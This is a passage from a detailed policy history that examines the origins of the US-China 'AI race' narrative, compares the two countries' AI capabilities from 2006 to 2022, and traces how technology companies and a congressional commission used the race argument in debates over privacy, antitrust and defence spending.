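Altman made the claim in private, so it cannot have done much to popularise the idea of a race. It matters more as an early case of a developer reportedly arguing for public money by citing a race to AGI, and not just to economic leadership. Seven years later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an American Manhattan Project of the same kind.

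### Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

In his 2018 book, *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, Lee made the fullest argument that China would catch up. He knew both industries well because he had led Google China and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. He also had a stake in the outcome as the founder of Sinovation Ventures, which invested in Chinese technology companies. Zwetsloot and colleagues devoted most of their essay to the book.

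Lee began from the view that recent progress in AI came almost entirely from a single breakthrough, deep learning. If so, most of the difficult research was finished and the world had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which the winners would be those who turned known methods into businesses. China was short of elite researchers but had plenty of competent engineers and very aggressive entrepreneurs. Because intellectual property was weakly protected, the entrepreneurs had learned to build things that rivals could not easily copy. Dianping, for instance, started as a restaurant review site, then built its own payment system and a fleet of delivery riders. Its American counterpart, Yelp, tried delivery but went back to reviews.

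The second part of Lee's argument was that once a developer has enough computing power and good enough engineers, the quantity of data determines how well an algorithm performs. China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and they used apps such as WeChat for everything from paying in shops to booking doctors. That made China "the Saudi Arabia of data". Lee concluded that, with a helpful government as well, China would "soon match or even overtake the United States".

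Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that China had more data but doubted that it was worth as much as Lee thought. Unlike oil, which is useful to anyone who owns it, a data set mostly helps with questions about the thing it records. Data on what Chinese readers click will improve a Chinese news app but do little for a submarine. Companies also struggle to use the data they have. Insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, had described how hard it was to combine data from its departments.

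They also rejected the idea that discovery was over. Deep learning had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations built on decades-old concepts, and such innovations were still appearing. This is the more serious objection, because Lee's case depends on research having slowed down. If it had not, laboratories doing fundamental research would keep making discoveries that implementers lacked, and Lee agreed that the United States was well ahead in fundamental research.

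American analysts, including Allen, had cited China's semiconductor fund, with its promised $150 billion, as an example of the support Beijing could provide. According to the reviewers, the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung alone had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017.

Lee's argument was better than these objections make it sound, at least for consumer products. He had good reasons to expect Chinese companies to apply known methods quickly, and he acknowledged American leads in business software and self-driving cars. He said much less about military power, or about why an advantage in payment apps should change the balance between states. He did not want an arms race, and in the last chapter he compared the international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. Reviewers paid more attention to the rest of the book,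 and The Economist's headline was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail".

### Counting the phrase

Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that before 2016, Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race", and only a handful of articles used the phrase. By November 2018, a search returned more than 50,000 results, and the news database LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week.

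The rise is too large to be an accident, but the numbers are imprecise. Google's totals are estimates that change from one search to the next, and they include copies. A Pakistani website for civil service candidates reposted the Foreign Affairs essay in full, and a search can count it again. The figures are not adjusted for the general growth in writing about AI, and they include articles that reject the phrase as well as articles that endorse it. "AI arms race" also does not have to mean the United States and China. The search undercounts too, because it misses everyone who wrote instead of a "race", a "Cold War" or a "Sputnik moment".

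The exact phrase appeared in LexisNexis in an article almost every week, or roughly fifty articles a year, which is very few for a database of that size. This suggests that the phrase had become familiar to people who followed technology policy but was still rare in the news as a whole.

Researchers at CSET later did this more carefully, looking for descriptions of AI as a race or competition rather than for one phrase. Their first study, *Mainframes*, searched more than 4,000 articles from three news outlets between 2012 and 2019 for AI development presented as a race between two or more actors. *Contending Frames* widened the search to more than seven million LexisNexis articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared competition with three other themes: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. CSET found that competition was the most common of the four.

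That result has limits too. The researchers suggested that most articles about AI, many of them ordinary financial reporting, may have avoided political commentary. The competition they counted was also not always between the United States and China. Among institutions outside the United States, the French and Russian governments most often used the language of competition to urge people to act.

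Wired wrote of a "New Global Arms Race" between superpowers in August 2017, and the Wall Street Journal wrote of "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018. Bloomberg reported in November 2018 that China was winning. A House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing titled *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* on 9 January 2018. Hass and Balin, of the Brookings Institution, wrote that under President Trump people invoked the Cold War almost daily to describe the rivalry with China and often compared the rivalry to an arms race.

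An example from September 2018 shows how loosely people were using evidence by then. Representatives Will Hurd and Robin Kelly published a report on AI warning that China was on track to pass the United States in research investment by the end of that year. The report put American spending at $497 billion in 2015, which must be the total for all research, since the federal government's own count for AI was about $1 billion. Roll Call covered the report in *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018), so a forecast about all research spending had become a forecast about AI.

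By this time some specialists were objecting. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) agreed that an arms race was coming but rejected the media's description of it as a "faceoff between the United States and China." It argued that many countries would compete at once because AI was general-purpose software. In a February 2019 CNAS report, Allen, who had thought Chinese dominance likely fourteen months earlier, wrote that American commentary on Chinese AI differed greatly from what he now believed to be the facts. He was still sure that Xi Jinping saw AI as critical to military and economic power.

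## What China could do in AI from 2006 to 2022

When Robert Work spoke about Chinese AI in December 2015, China had been publishing more AI papers than the United States for nine years, by one count, but it bought most of its chips from abroad. By the end of 2022, it had matched or passed the United States on several measures of cited research, and it used some kinds of AI very widely. It still depended on foreign chips, and its best language models were roughly two years behind the American ones.

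### Papers

Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, date China's lead in the number of AI papers to 2006. Their 2019 study, done at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, covered more than two million papers. The surge in Chinese papers began around 2001 and peaked in 2010, long before the July 2017 plan.

Another database, OpenAlex, gives almost the same date. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses it to calculate each country's share of AI papers, dividing the credit for joint papers between the countries involved. China's share rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 29 percent in 2010, nearly twice the American share. By 2015 it had fallen to 17 percent, compared with just under 16 percent for the United States, and a wide gap opened again only after 2020.

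Other counts put the change later. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, shows China ahead in journals alone, briefly in 2004 and then again from 2017. A report that Fudan University helped to write, described in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*, ranks China first only from 2018. The databases cover different publications, and scholars have no agreed definition of an AI paper. So when the White House published its charts of deep-learning papers in 2016, the United States was either ahead or behind in AI papers as a whole, depending on the count used.

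### Cited papers

For a long time the average Chinese AI paper had little influence. *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?*, from Times Higher Education, reports that China published about 41,000 AI papers from 2011 to 2015, compared with almost 25,500 from the United States, but ranked 34th for citations per paper, adjusted for subject and year. Many weak papers lower a country's average even if it also publishes plenty of excellent ones.

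Cady and Etzioni got around that problem by ranking each year's papers by citations and calculating each country's share of the top 50, 10 and 1 percent. In the top 10 percent, the American share had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5 percent. They then extended straight lines fitted to the last five years of data. If those trends held, China would pass the United States in the top 50 percent in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.

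The method was rough. An institution counted as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, so the Chinese company Alibaba was classed as American. The two researchers found that fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation, so this can't have mattered much. The timing of the data collection is a bigger problem. They took their data in February 2019, when papers from 2018 had had little time to gather citations, so the last point on each line was the least reliable.

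Even so, the forecasts held up well and were, if anything, too cautious. Nikkei Asia's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, based on a study with the publisher Elsevier, found that China passed the United States in the top 10 percent of papers in 2019 and had 7,401 such papers by 2021, about 70 percent more than the United States. CSET found that Chinese output in the top 5 percent rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. Wagner's *China now publishes more high-quality science than any other nation* reports that Chinese papers from 2022 outnumbered American ones two to one in the top 1 percent, three years before the forecast date, though she too counted very recent papers. None of these studies tests the forecast for the top half, but China had almost certainly passed the United States there too, since it led in both total papers and the top 10 percent.

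Part of this rise comes from the number of Chinese authors, because a country with more researchers has more people at home to cite its work. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers received only 35 percent of their citations from outside China. The two countries' totals also overlap, since collaborations between American and Chinese researchers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019.

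The United States was still far ahead in the most cited papers. In *Must read*, Zavrel (2023) ranked the 100 most cited AI papers of each year from 2020 to 2022 and called reports of a Chinese overtaking "highly exaggerated". American institutions contributed to 78 of the 100 in 2020 and 68 in 2022, according to RTInsights' *Top 100 Most Cited AI Papers Signal Industry Direction* (2023). This does not contradict Wagner, because 100 papers are only a small part of the top 1 percent. If the world publishes 135,000 AI papers a year, as Nikkei counted for 2021, the top 1 percent is 1,350 papers. The list is short, but it includes the papers that introduced GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A paper's nationality can be unclear here too. The list credits one of the top papers of 2021, on a method for recognising images, to Microsoft, but the company's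 Beijing laboratory produced it.

The United States also kept its lead at conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most important work. CSET counted papers at 13 leading conferences and found that China's share grew from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. This lead explains a result that Stanford HAI's *AI Report* called "not entirely clear": in 2020 China passed the United States for the first time in its share of citations to AI journals, but the United States still had more conference papers, and they received more citations.

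Studies disagree about which country's average paper was cited more in later years. Hung finds that China passed the United States in citations per paper around 2018 or 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University data project, reports an average of 42.8 citations for American articles from 2017 to 2022 and 22.1 for Chinese ones. Because these findings conflict so much, neither is strong evidence.

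The papers' subjects mattered more for later events. CSET found that China's top papers clustered in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while American ones clustered in new deep-learning algorithms, including transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors. Counting all cited AI papers gives these subjects equal weight, so the two countries could appear level in 2019 just as the United States was pulling ahead in language models.

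### Ding's index

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute tried to quantify how China and the United States compared in AI overall. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) built an AI Potential Index from four drivers of AI progress. For each driver, he chose one or more measurable proxies, expressed them as shares of the world total and averaged them. The index is the unweighted average of the four results.

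| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market (2015); money raised by makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at the AAAI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | Number of AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012 to 2016); funding for AI start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
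| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

On this index, China had about half of America's capabilities. Kai-Fu Lee and Baidu's Qi Lu had both argued that China's data would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere, and Ding used the index to test this. China led by 14.5 points on data and trailed by 76.1 points on the other three drivers together. Data would have to count about five times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to score equally.

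Ding called the index a first attempt and listed several of its faults. The number of phone users doesn't measure the quality of the data or whether a company can combine them. He weighted the drivers equally because AI experts could not agree on which mattered most. The hardware score relies partly on FPGA makers, although graphics processors (GPUs) were the most important chips for training. The investment figures are also uncertain, because another source he cites puts investment in Chinese companies at $9.6 billion, while his index uses $2.6 billion. But using the larger estimates for both countries changes the scores little, leaving China at about 19 and the United States at 33.

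More seriously, the index is an average, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but a developer with unlimited data and no good chips can't train a leading model. The index also measures inputs rather than results. It is good evidence that China was well behind in early 2018, but it isn't a reliable measure of the exact gap.

Ding made this argument in June 2019 in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He said that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, and that the United States had lasting advantages in the quality of its research and researchers, in the foundations of the industry such as chips, and in important subfields. He was right about chips and language models through 2022, but the American advantage in research quality was already shrinking, since Chinese authors drew level in the top 5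 percent of papers that same year.

### Where researchers trained and worked

China educated a large share of the world's best AI researchers, and most of them left. MacroPolo (2020), the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading conference that accepts about one in five submissions. Nearly a third had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, more than in any other country, but most of them had gone on to study and work in the United States.

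In 2019 China's share was much smaller among the top 2 percent, at 10 percent compared with 35 percent for the United States, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy but Who's Powering AI* (2025). In 2022 the shares were 26 and 28 percent. A group this small can change a good deal from one conference to the next, but this shift is large.

Counting researchers by where they worked gives a different result. TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* puts 65 percent of top researchers in the United States in 2019 and only 12 percent in China in 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the United States as still "far and away the leading destination" for the top 2 percent in 2022. China gained more ground among roughly the top fifth. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that the share working in the United States fell from almost three-fifths to two-fifths between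 2019 and 2022.

Many of China's graduates therefore strengthened American AI research. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, most often in China, and that 87 percent of these were still with American institutions in September 2022. Relying on them also made the American lead fragile, because they could go home.

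### Foreign chips

Chips were China's clearest weakness. Ding reports that China had 4 percent of the world semiconductor market in 2015, while the United States had 50 percent, and that Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits. Developers train most AI models on GPUs, which can do many simple calculations at once. Four of the ten largest American chip companies specialised in GPUs, compared with none of the ten largest Chinese ones. Xuedong Huang, a Microsoft researcher, called GPUs "the real weapon" and estimated that one of his speech recognition projects would have taken four years longer without them.

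China did better on one hardware measure, the number of supercomputers it had among the world's 500 fastest. It had 76 in 2014 and 159 in June 2017, when the United States had 168, and it took the lead that November. But a supercomputer built for weather forecasts or physics isn't necessarily much use for training neural networks, and a country can have fast computers without being able to make the chips inside them.

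China was still behind in chip manufacturing in 2022. That July, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making 7-nanometre chips for bitcoin mining. TSMC of Taiwan had been making 7-nanometre chips in volume since 2018 and had moved on to more advanced ones. Relying on foreign chips did little to slow Chinese developers for most of these years, because they could buy Nvidia's best GPUs, but it left them exposed if the US government stopped the sales.

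### Language models before ChatGPT

OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 could write passable essays and answer questions without special training for each task. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Chinese laboratories responded quickly to GPT-3 with larger models. In April 2021, Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters. They trained it on Huawei's own AI chips, which shows that China could design such chips, though TSMC manufactured them. In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. *China overtakes US in AI research*, a news article from that August, called the parameter count "a measure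 of how smart an AI model is".

Parameter count is a poor measure of a language model's ability. Wu Dao 2.0 used a design called a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, so most of the parameters are unused at any moment. Google had already described a model of this type with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on more text, beat an earlier DeepMind model four times as large. Wu Dao 2.0 showed that a Chinese institute had the money, engineers and computers for very large projects, but not that China had the best language model.

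Researchers at Tsinghua University publicly released GLM-130B in August 2022, a little over two years after GPT-3 appeared. They trained it on Nvidia GPUs and reported that it beat the original GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests. By then Google had built PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and much stronger results, and OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions. OpenAI's work led to ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, when no Chinese company had a comparable product.

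The two-year lag is only an estimate, based on one university model and tests in English, and a company may have had a better model that it kept private. But the estimate is consistent with the cited papers, in which American researchers led in the methods behind language models.

### Face recognition, payments and health codes

Chinese companies were strongest in products visible on city streets, such as face recognition. The Shanghai company Yitu won an accuracy prize in a 2017 face recognition contest run by the research agency of the US intelligence services. Chinese police were eager customers. Ding wrote in 2018 that the Ministry of Public Security was reportedly building the world's largest face recognition database and was testing extensive surveillance in Xinjiang, the western region where the government was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in large numbers.

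Mobile payment was even more widespread. Kai-Fu Lee's firm and a consultancy estimated in a 2017 report, which Ding cites, that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. Americans had less reason to switch because nearly all of them had bank cards. Payment companies use AI to detect fraud and get training data from the payments, though paying by phone isn't itself AI.

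The Covid-19 pandemic tested how fast the Chinese state could introduce a digital system. The first health code appeared in Hangzhou in February 2020, in the payment app Alipay, and other cities soon copied it. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on their travel and contacts, and later also on test results. People needed a green code to enter a shop or board a train. In June 2022, some officials in Henan province misused the system by turning codes red to stop bank customers from protesting over frozen deposits. The codes are good evidence of how far the state could reach into daily life, but they mostly applied fixed rules to large databases, which makes them weak evidence of advanced AI.

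Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China was much better at producing AI research than at spreading AI through its economy. He points to limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. Lee held nearly the opposite view, that China would win by putting known methods to use. Both can be partly right, since Lee wrote mainly about consumer apps and Ding about the whole economy.

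Whether China ever led the United States in funding for AI start-ups depends on which deals one counts as AI. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups and American ones 38 percent, according to figures Ding used from the research firm CB Insights. But NCSES's *Production and Trade of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, a US government report that uses another firm's data, gives the United States 54 percent of AI venture capital for 2017 and 2018 and China 28 percent in 2018. China's share had risen sharply from a very low base.

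### What outsiders knew about military use

There was little public evidence about the Chinese military's use of AI. Ding found in 2018 that most Chinese academic writing on military AI was abstract and speculative, and that much of it discussed projects at the Pentagon's DARPA. He expected the PLA to adopt more unmanned vehicles, and noted that it was investing in drone swarms and in missiles with more automated guidance. He warned that the most sensitive programmes would be secret.

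Purchase records later gave firmer evidence of China's military spending on AI. In 2021, CSET researchers examined nearly 350 AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned arms companies had awarded in 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Estimates of American spending were in the same range, though they varied widely depending on what they included. The contracts show that the PLA was buying AI on a substantial scale by 2020, but not how well any of it worked or what either side spent in secret.

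### Was China already strong?

China's publication record complicates the claim that talk of an AI race came before China's capabilities. When Ted Cruz said in November 2016 that American leadership in AI could soon change, China had led in the number of papers for up to ten years and was gaining fast in cited papers, so his statement was sound as a forecast about science. Even Schmidt's prediction that China would catch up by 2020 holds up if the test is highly cited papers, though not if it is chips or language models.

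The objection is less convincing for the stronger claims. By these measures China was not winning in 2017 or 2018, contrary to some headlines. Andrew Yang had a case in 2019 if he meant research papers, but he spoke of an arms race, and nobody outside the two governments knew enough to say who was ahead in military AI. The evidence was weakest for a race to AGI. When Sam Altman reportedly told officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", China depended on foreign GPUs and had roughly half of America's capabilities on Ding's index, which is generous to China because it counts phone users. China's language models were still behind America's five years later.

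| Indicator | When China drew level, or the gap in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Number of papers | Level around 2006 in the Allen Institute and OpenAlex counts; 2017 or 2018 in others |
| Highly cited papers | Level in 2019 for the top 5 and 10 percent; ahead by 2022 for the top 1 percent |
| The 100 most cited papers | Not level: American institutions on 68 of the 100 in 2022 |
| Researchers, by where they took their first degree | Nearly level in the top 2 percent in 2022: China 26 percent, United States 28 percent |
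| Researchers, by where they worked | Not level: 12 percent of the top 2 percent in China in 2022, with the United States far ahead |
| Chips and compute | Not level: about four years behind TSMC in manufacturing, and reliant on Nvidia for training |
| Frontier models | Not level: roughly two years behind |
| Civilian deployment | Ahead in mobile payments by 2017 and strong in face recognition; behind in use across the economy, in Ding's view |
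| Military use | Unknown: spending in a similar range by 2020, with no public test of results |

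## The race argument in Congress and at the Pentagon, 2018 to 2023

From 2018, American technology companies cited Chinese competition in disputes over laws and contracts that affected them directly. Facebook cited it when senators considered privacy rules and when critics called for the company to be broken up. Palantir, Scale AI and other defence suppliers cited it when they wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Over the same years, a commission created by Congress made the fullest official case that the United States could lose its lead in AI.

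### Privacy rules

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared before the Senate's judiciary and commerce committees on 10 April 2018. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he called Facebook "an idealistic and optimistic company". The senators mostly wanted to know how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of its users.

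Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah asked Mark Zuckerberg what kinds of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg answered that companies should "obtain special consent for special features like face recognition", according to VentureBeat. But he said American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors and others". Later in the hearing, Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska suggested that nobody could have built Facebook in China. When Zuckerberg replied that China had some very strong internet companies, Sullivan told him he was supposed to agree.

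Critics have sometimes overstated the first remark. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wrote in *US-China AI Race* (2023) that Zuckerberg had presented consent requirements for face recognition as a risk. In fact, he accepted special consent and objected to unspecified rules that might go further. He was right that Chinese companies were strong in face recognition, but much of their advantage came from police customers and government photo databases, which Facebook would not have had under any American privacy law.

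The argument came up again in September 2022, when a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said a proposed federal privacy law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, could make American companies less competitive while the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". China's own national privacy law had been in force since November 2021. The AI Now Institute cites specialists who reject the idea that Chinese companies can use personal data as they like, though they don't consider China's rules sufficient or assume that officials enforce them.

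The American bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 that July but never reached the House floor. The main public dispute was over whether it should override stricter state laws, especially California's, so the China argument probably did little to stop it.

### Breaking up the platforms

Zuckerberg had also brought notes to the 2018 hearing, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them. His prepared answer if a senator proposed splitting up Facebook was that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

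He made the same argument publicly that July in an interview with the technology site Recode. If the United States decided to "clip the wings" of its companies, he said, others would take their place, and he suggested that these would be Chinese. "And they do not share the values that we have", he added, as quoted by Firstpost. Some politicians who criticized the companies shared this worry. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, thought break-ups were worth debating but feared what would happen "if we kneecapped American companies and they were simply replaced by Chinese tech companies", as quoted in Axios' *Tech giants' new defense* (2018).

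Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, used the argument in May 2019. She told CNBC that Americans who worried about the size of their own technology companies also worried about Chinese ones, and that the Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". That October Zuckerberg pointed out that six of the ten largest internet platforms were Chinese. Tech Brew (2019) replied that Chinese platforms owed much of their size to a home market of 1.4 billion people, and that Facebook was doing well enough with 2.7 billion monthly users.

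Sandberg was right that Beijing would not break up its companies in the American sense, but it did put pressure on them. In April 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and they also acted against Tencent. Some scholars see this as the state reasserting control over private business. Whatever the motive, American lobbyists could no longer say that only American companies faced this kind of pressure.

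In September 2021, with several antitrust bills before the House, the lobbying shifted from economic arguments to national security ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the bills. It argued that a ban on many acquisitions by large American platforms would leave their foreign rivals free to keep buying companies. It also warned that rules requiring platforms to share data and work with other services could give foreign companies access to sensitive information.

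Twelve former security officials then sent House leaders a letter along similar lines. They included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or worked with. Several held positions at Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm whose clients reportedly included Google, and others advised the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Facebook helped fund.

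Those ties were a reason for Congress to ask for evidence for the letter's main claim, that smaller American companies would do worse against Chinese ones. They don't refute the letter, since former intelligence officials know a good deal about foreign threats to data. The Biden administration had already taken the opposite view in an executive order that July, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition and not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The success of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, complicates both sides' arguments. It showed that a Chinese company could take users from Facebook, as Zuckerberg had warned, but this happened even though Facebook had not been broken up.

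None of the bills that the industry's paper opposed became law. The companies also lobbied against the bills in many other ways, so nobody can say how much the China argument contributed. That argument later became part of a broader case against regulating AI, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces.

### Defence contracts

In June 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several companies that wanted military work argued that Google's decision would help China. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, reportedly took over part of the Maven work. In March 2019 it also won an Army contract worth more than $800 million for an intelligence system.

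Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman, went furthest. In a speech in July 2019 he asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated what he called Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", and said the FBI and CIA should investigate. Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, said later that month that he and President Trump had looked into Google's work in China and found nothing that raised concerns.

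Thiel had also invested in Anduril, a defence start-up whose founder, Palmer Luckey, complained that American technology companies were unwilling to give the military their best AI engineers. The Intercept reported that Luckey cited nuclear weapons as a precedent: "If we had not been the leader, we would not have dictated the rules." Both men stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more AI from companies willing to sell it. Their complaint had a basis, because Google had declined military work while running an AI centre in Beijing, but the centre's existence did not show that Chinese spies had got anything from it.

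In April 2023 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence supplier Palantir, urged senators to spend at least 5 percent of the defence budget on capabilities that would terrify America's adversaries. That would have been more than $40 billion a year.

Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July 2023. His company labelled the data that developers use to train AI models, and in January 2022 it had won a federal agreement worth up to $249 million. Wang said that the Chinese military was spending 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI, about ten times the Pentagon's share of 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

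Both halves of the comparison have some support, but they measure different things. Georgetown researchers made the best public estimate for China, using purchase records for 2020.

| What the count covers | Amount | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| China, AI-related equipment and systems, 2020 | More than $1.6 billion | About 0.9 percent of the official budget |
| Pentagon request, AI only, 2021 | About $0.8 billion | About 0.1 percent |
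| Pentagon request, AI and autonomy together, 2021 | About $2.5 billion | About 0.35 percent |
| Bloomberg Government's estimate for the Pentagon, 2020 | $5 billion | About 0.7 percent |

The Georgetown count includes autonomous vehicles, which the Pentagon lists under autonomy. When both counts include them, the tenfold gap shrinks to less than threefold, and with Bloomberg Government's wider estimate it almost disappears. Most analysts also think China spends more on its military than its official budget shows, which would lower its percentage further. In dollars, the United States was probably spending at least as much as China.

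Wang's figure is therefore defensible as a comparison of two published numbers but misleading as a measure of effort. He concluded from it that the Pentagon should organise and label far more of the data it collected, which was the service Scale AI sold. There were good reasons to do this even without the figure.

Independent analysts with no AI to sell could make a similar mistake. In 2019, Elsa Kania told Politico that the Chinese city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, and that American government investment was lower "by an order of magnitude". She was comparing a local government's announced plan with actual federal budgets, although planned and actual spending had already differed widely in the case of China's semiconductor fund.

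### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Congressional leaders chose twelve of its fifteen members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. Among other things, the commission had to study how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI for national security. This wording implied that the country already had an advantage and needed to protect it.

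The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence elected Eric Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work as vice chairman. Both had called for a Sputnik-style response in 2017, before the commission existed. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In December 2022, after the commission had closed, their four companies shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

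Schmidt left Alphabet's board in June 2019 but remained a major shareholder. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had kept investing in AI start-ups while chairman, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Work sat on the board of Raytheon, a large weapons maker. Several members had no such stake, including the government scientist Steve Chien and Jason Matheny, who had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

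Congress wanted commissioners who understood the technology, and many people who did worked for companies that sold it. The commission's decision to hold its early meetings in private is harder to defend than its membership. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in December 2019 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

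The commission published an interim report in November 2019 and its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work opened the final report with a warning that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission found that China was a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. It thought China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change.

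The commission cited as evidence the July 2017 plan, state support for Chinese AI companies, the theft of American technology and the Chinese military's plans for "intelligentized" warfare. It also warned that the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance might spread abroad. Its most concrete evidence of weakness was that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips, most of which came from Taiwan, 110 miles off China's coast.

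The findings on peers and applications hold up well against what China could do in 2021, when it had caught up with the United States in highly cited papers and was very strong in face recognition and payments. The forecast was conditional, and its ten-year period has not ended. The military evidence was weaker because much of it came from Chinese plans and writings rather than from systems in use. The point about Taiwan was serious but applied to both countries, because Chinese developers depended on the same factories.

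Congress acted on some of the commission's proposals and ignored others.

| Recommendation | What Congress had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Pay for chip factories in the United States and stay two generations ahead of China | Provided about $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 |
| Build a National AI Research Resource, giving researchers shared data and computing power | Created a task force to plan it, in a law of January 2021, but no permanent resource |
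| Found a National Technology Foundation | Created a smaller technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation |
| Add $40 billion for federal AI research | Authorised more research spending but provided much less |
| Spend at least $8 billion a year on military AI research | Did not reach this on the Pentagon's own narrow count |
| Set up a technology council under the vice president and a digital service academy | Created neither |

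The commission also asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, which later became a central part of American policy.

The race argument had more effect on spending than on the fights over privacy and antitrust, where Congress passed no law. The AI Now Institute calls it perhaps "the single most productive argument" for government support of AI. But a bill to subsidise chip factories had been before Congress since June 2020, and the pandemic had shown how much damage a chip shortage could do, so the commission was not solely responsible for the subsidies.

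The commission went against the interests of several of its own members when it called the concentration of AI in a few companies a threat to American competitiveness. It said the cost of computing left start-ups with "narrowing paths to growth", and proposed the shared research resource as a remedy. The AI Now Institute objected that the government would probably have to rent the computers for it from the same few companies. That is a fair criticism of the remedy, but the commission's warning about concentration is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply spoke for Big Tech.

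After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued the work through a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In 2022 the group wrote that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its lead.

### The case against race talk

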